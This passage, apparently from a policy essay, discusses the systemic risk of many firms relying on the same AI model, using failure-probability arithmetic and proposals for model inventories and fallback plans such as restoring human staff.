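Large firms that rely on the same few models can fail together, even if each supervises its agents well. Suppose 300 firms use one model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that stops them all. An average of three firms a year would fail, but in most years none would, and occasionally all 300 would fail at once. If the firms were split equally among three unrelated models with the same chance of failure, the average would still be three a year, but the chance of all 300 failing in the same year would drop from one in a hundred to one in a million.

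Real models are not that independent, so using several would help less, and perhaps much less against a weakness they all shared, such as obeying instructions hidden in an invoice.

A rule for large deployers could lead more firms to depend on the same supplier. If auditors became familiar with one supplier's agents and passed them quickly, firms would have a reason to choose that supplier. The rule could also reveal this dependence for the first time. If each inventory recorded which model an agent used, the authority could see, for example, that 200 companies depended on one version of one model for their payments. It would still need the developers' records to find out how many small firms did too.

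Once the authority knew this, it could ask the most important firms to keep a substitute ready. The substitute could be a second model, but the firm would have to test it separately. If most firms chose the same one, a failure of the first model would send all their work to the second at once. Having people take over is safer in principle, provided they still work at the firm and know how to do the job. A retailer that dismissed its invoice clerks two years ago could still write a convincing plan for bringing them back, so the authority would learn more by asking it to switch the agent off for a day.
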